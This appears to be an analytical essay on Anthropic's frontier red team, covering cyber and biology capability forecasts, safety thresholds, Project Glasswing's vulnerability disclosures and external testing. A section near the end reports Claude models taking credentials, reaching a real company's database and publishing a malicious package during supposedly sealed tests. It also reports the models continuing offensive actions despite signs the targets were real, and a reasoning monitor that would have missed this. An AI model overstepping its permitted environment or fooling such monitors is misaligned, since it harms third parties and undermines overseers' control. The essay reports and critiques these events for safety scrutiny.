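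A better comparison is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, on which Epoch AI confirmed that different developers' scores are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59 percent in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai had meanwhile released GLM-5.3, which the Frontier Red Team itself compared with Mythos Preview at building exploits. Rivals therefore caught up sooner than even the early end of the forecast. This suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating, since a company trying to alarm people would probably have predicted a shorter gap. Defenders also had less of a head start than Graham had apparently expected.

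The other forecast is Anthropic's more than Graham's. In his written testimony, Graham used "we" when he predicted that "a country of geniuses in a data center" might exist as soon as the end of 2026 or early 2027. The phrase comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which used it to describe millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Anthropic had given the White House the same dates in March 2025.

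The period is still under way. In the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic judged the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and outside testing by the evaluation group METR supported that judgment. By that standard, the geniuses had not arrived by September. But stronger models existed. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased one called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Zero Energy runs also involved original security research, so models may reach that standard in some fields well before others. Because the testimony says only that it "may be possible", almost no outcome would refute the claim.

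### Biology

In March 2025, the team also reported rapid gains in biology. Within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below world-class virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It also beat experts at planning how to clone DNA, but was still worse than they were at reading scientific figures.

But a model that can answer questions may still be unable to help someone make a weapon. In small trials, Anthropic asked its own employees and outside participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude seemed to do better than those who had only the internet, but even the best plan written with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Biodefence experts who tested the model were divided, and Anthropic concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a beginner through the key practical steps.

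Uplift is hard to measure in biology. In a hacking test, the model either gets the flag or doesn't, and a computer can rerun the test overnight. But researchers can't ethically ask beginners to build a pathogen and count how many succeed, so they have to use substitutes such as written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work. They also need a comparison group without the model, and enough people in each group to separate the model's help from differences in talent. Anthropic's own trials were small. Building a pathogen also requires things no chatbot supplies, such as equipment, materials and manual skill.

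Long plans make the results even harder to interpret. Suppose a project has ten steps and one failure ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the project about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, the figure is 35 percent, and at 95 percent it is 60 percent. Real steps are neither equally difficult nor independent, but the general pattern still holds. A model could therefore improve for years while every complete plan still failed, and then become dangerous rather quickly, so "critical mistakes remain" is less reassuring than it sounds.

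Anthropic's safety policy grades models by AI Safety Level (ASL), and each higher level requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, though it had not shown that the model would.

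Graham was similarly guarded on CBS's *60 Minutes* that November. He said that if a model can help make a biological weapon, the same capabilities can usually help make vaccines and speed up treatments. The remark gives no rate of progress, but it explains why a developer can't simply delete the knowledge.

*Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that in February 2026 Anthropic moved away from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall judgements of risk. It kept two reference points for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of summaries, says Mythos Preview had probably reached it. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and the rare expertise they need. In September Anthropic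 judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

Outsiders have criticised how Anthropic reaches that judgement. Mowshowitz objects that the newer definition of the novel-weapons threshold covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other routes to such a weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are probably more realistic than automated ones, but they are slow, and new models now arrive every few months.

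Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 raised its estimate of biological risk because of a gap in the company's safeguards, not because a model had improved. For eleven months, Anthropic had run contractors' conversations without its filters against biological weapons, and its earlier report had overlooked the platforms they used. The company retroactively changed February's risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a separate lapse, a few contractors used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without blocking filters.

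Graham seems more confident about cyber than about biology. He gives Congress a cyber trend with a result for each year, but on biology he describes what would follow if a model could help with weapons. Some of this difference is because the hearing was about cybersecurity. But it also matches the evidence, which includes doubling times for hacking and nothing comparable for biological weapons.

The August report's main threat models cover autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyber attacks, the field in which Graham can best show rapid progress. Mowshowitz understands the argument for leaving them out, that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them anyway.

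## What Graham says an early-warning team should do

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that his team's job is to build "an early warning system for advanced risks from AI". He said the system is meant to let Anthropic reduce those risks and to help everyone else prepare "as far in advance as possible". Early warning in this sense means that, before a dangerous capability is widely available, the team finds it and tells people who can act on it.

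Graham describes the procedure in parts, which together form a sequence. His team tests a model before release, and someone then decides whether the results cross a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. If they do, Anthropic tells the government and other developers, gives defenders a head start, and publishes what it safely can. Graham said least about the decision, and he mentioned no threshold at the hearing. The thresholds come from Anthropic's safety policy, with its ASL grades.

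Graham's team tests a model to find the worst that someone could do with it, or that it might do by itself, whereas a company usually tests a product to find out whether it works for its customers. The team's results also matter to people who will never buy the model. A bank needs to know that models can now break into systems like its own, even if the model tested never goes on sale, because another developer may soon sell an equally capable one.

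Catching misuse is different again, because by then the attack has begun. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of 2025, a handful of the break-ins had already succeeded. Andrew Ogles, who chaired the hearing, asked Graham whether to treat the episode as an early warning. It was one only for future targets, since it came too late for the organisations already hacked. Graham asked for quick, sensitive channels to report new patterns of attack, and added that companies and government must also share information "prior to the attack occurring". He said Anthropic regularly briefs others on what models can do as they advance.

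### Ten days in February 2025

The team's best-known hard decision was about biology. According to Hvylya, a news site retelling a *TIME* investigation, five members were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025 when they received results from a controlled trial indicating that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the data in a hotel room but still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed its release by ten days.

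The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) describes what seems to be the same alarm from Amodei's side. In mid-February, only days before the release, he received a message that senior members of the safety team were worried that, without the right safeguards, the model could help create bioweapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models at the time.

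Ten days is probably too short to recruit and test many more participants. The delay gave the team time to look harder at the evidence it had, but the team may not have gathered much more.

Anthropic then released the model despite the ambiguous result. That May, it began to treat ambiguity as a reason for precaution, giving Claude Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections without proof that the model needed them. The later policy suits early warning better, because a team that waits for clear proof of a biological danger may not have it until an attack occurs.

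The episode shows that a warning from inside the company could stop a release, at least briefly, when delay was expensive. But the warning came late. Delay works as long as nobody else has a similar model, though a few days' notice would have been of little use to a health service. No one outside the company had to agree to the release, either. Two months earlier, Schechner had reported that companies largely determined for themselves whether their AI could do catastrophic harm.

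### Project Glasswing

The test results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were much clearer, and defenders could act on them. Software flaws can be fixed, so telling the right people early might remove part of the danger instead of only postponing it.

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It wanted to develop safeguards first and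 test them on a less dangerous model.

Some early cases went as intended. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it, and the maintainers fixed it before the public learned of it.

Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July, and published results on 22 May in a post also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were probably on the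 way, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Graham told Fox Business in July, "I think this has been a major success," but didn't say how he measured success. The May figures support him if the aim was to find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. They support him much less if the aim was to get the flaws fixed in time, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only a few weeks after he spoke.

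In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, too, thought this was less certain than the model's skill at exploiting them.

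Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. For many flaws it instead published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once a fix is out, Anthropic can release the original description, and anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company had it when the hash was published. But outsiders can't tell from a hash how serious a flaw is or whether anyone is fixing it. Anthropic also published a ledger of its disclosures on 22 May, but Garrity (2026), a security researcher who has followed the project since April, found that it wasn't updated until around the start of September. This delay is harder to excuse, because publishing a count of fixes wouldn't help attackers. The public ledger was two months out of date when Graham gave his verdict.

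The head start may not have been exclusive either. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. A source said the group had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through one of its vendors' systems. If the report is right, the group seems to have done no harm, but a hostile intelligence service might have gained access the same way and would have kept it secret.

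In October Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent. Qualifying security professionals can now apply for one of three access tiers that let them use its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. Glasswing's members move into the tier called Specialized Access. Defenders therefore keep some advantage over ordinary users of Claude, but not over attackers who use another company's model.

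### Getting fixes installed

A flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, reports it and writes a fix, and everyone who runs the software installs that fix. Glasswing mostly speeds up the steps before installation.

Michael Coates, the cybersecurity investor who testified beside Graham, gave the House Committee on Homeland Security figures from Verizon's 2025 data breach report on how quickly flaws are fixed and exploited. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of vulnerabilities in network edge devices, which connect a private network to the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do it. A US government catalogue lists only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and attackers could begin mass exploitation of these in a median of five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show that every flaw stays open to attack for 27 days, but attackers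 are often much faster than owners to act on the flaws that matter most.

Suppose Glasswing gives a manufacturer four months' notice of a flaw in its routers, and the manufacturer releases a good fix. Attackers can then compare the old software with the new to work out what changed, and a capable model makes that easier. If that takes attackers five days and a typical owner needs 32 to install the fix, most owners are exposed for weeks, just as they would have been with one month's notice. More notice gives the manufacturer time to write and test a better fix, but it doesn't make owners such as hospitals install it sooner.

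Patching was already getting worse before Mythos Preview. CyberScoop, citing Verizon's next study, reports that more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalogue's critical flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's researchers said there were often too many vulnerabilities and too little time to fix them, and Glasswing adds thousands more vulnerabilities.

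Graham told Fox Business that industry had to work out which fixes to prioritise and how to distribute them quickly enough that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws afterwards. At the hearing he said that making models good enough "isn't sufficient" and asked the government to identify the infrastructure that most needs defending. The head start is probably most useful where a partner can update its customers' machines automatically, as makers of phones and web browsers often can. It is least useful to the small businesses, schools and hospitals that Coates worried about, which often rely on slow manual processes.

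### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing before release is supposed to find danger while it is still contained. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests.

The models were working on capture-the-flag problems in environments run by Irregular, an outside security company. In its instructions, Anthropic said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. One model took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards, as testers often do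 to measure a model's full ability, so it was relying mainly on the environment being sealed.

Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. It started the review on 23 July, the day Graham expressed concern on television about models breaking containment. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The July account doesn't identify which Anthropic team ran the tests, so blaming Graham's would be unfair without more evidence.

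Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Researchers replayed parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

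Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is a more basic failure than a badly sealed test, because the checks exist to give such warnings. The company had measured how well its models could hack, but it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time.

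One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic says its other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour.

### Who should judge the results

Anthropic trains the models, tests them, decides whether they are too dangerous, and earns money when it releases them. This can affect the outcome even if everyone is honest. When a trial is ambiguous and a release is days away, the people deciding have a strong reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

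Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's own arguments need checking. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true, and the review didn't cover hacking or biology. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR unpublished material, but the review came out in May, a month after the company had announced a stronger model. METR has since agreed to investigate the hacking incidents as well, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

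Schneier's point about publicity applies beyond Glasswing. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is very good, and Glasswing introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. But a warning can be good for business and still be correct, and outside tests confirmed much of this one. The disclosures of July and September are also poor advertising. The publicity is more a reason to want outside tests than to ignore the warning.

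The objection that Anthropic builds the thing it warns about is harder to answer, since nobody would have needed protection from Mythos Preview if Anthropic hadn't built it. Anthropic replies that such abilities were going to spread anyway, and the release of GPT-5.5 within weeks supports this. If Anthropic had held back, defenders might have first met these abilities in a product that anyone could use. Yet Epoch AI put Mythos Preview well ahead of the trend, and competitors may work faster once they have seen what is possible. An early-warning team can't settle this, because it tests models after the company has decided to build them. In September Anthropic cited the gaps in its testing as one reason to support a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing AI development.

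Graham proposes to address the problem of self-assessment by involving the government. He told Fox Business that the whole industry should work with it on testing standards and publish the results before release. Anthropic already lets CAISI test Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, and Britain's AISI tests them too. In a written answer after the hearing, Graham asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently and fund it to develop methods that keep up with new capabilities. He argued that the government is unusually well placed to do this because intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy know how adversaries might use a model.

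A permanent CAISI would make warnings more credible, and its tests would also cover Anthropic's competitors if they took part. But Graham didn't ask Congress to make the tests compulsory or to let CAISI stop a release. He supported "light-touch guardrails", under which the largest developers would disclose how they test and what they find. A developer could still get a bad result, publish it and release the model. Government testing doesn't solve the containment problem either, since AISI reported that it had an incident of its own while testing Claude Mythos 5.

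Warnings also need someone to receive them. When Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, Graham couldn't name one. He was also unfamiliar with what the department and its cyber agency, CISA, could see when attackers misused AI. This is partly because his team's main partner, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. But CISA helps protect the infrastructure that Graham wants to defend, and Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, said the agency had lost hundreds of employees that year. Asked whether threat information was moving fast enough, Graham said, "It should always happen faster and more."

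In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI followed a similar order after finding weaknesses in cryptography, telling the government first and restricting access to the findings. This was the companies' decision, not a statement by Graham. A useful head start may have to be much longer for such weaknesses than for an ordinary software flaw. Coates told the committee that replacing encryption that quantum computers could break would take years and affect hardware as well as software, and a serious weakness in another widely used method might require similar work. The companies would then have to keep the details secret for years, which may be hard given that outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the first day.
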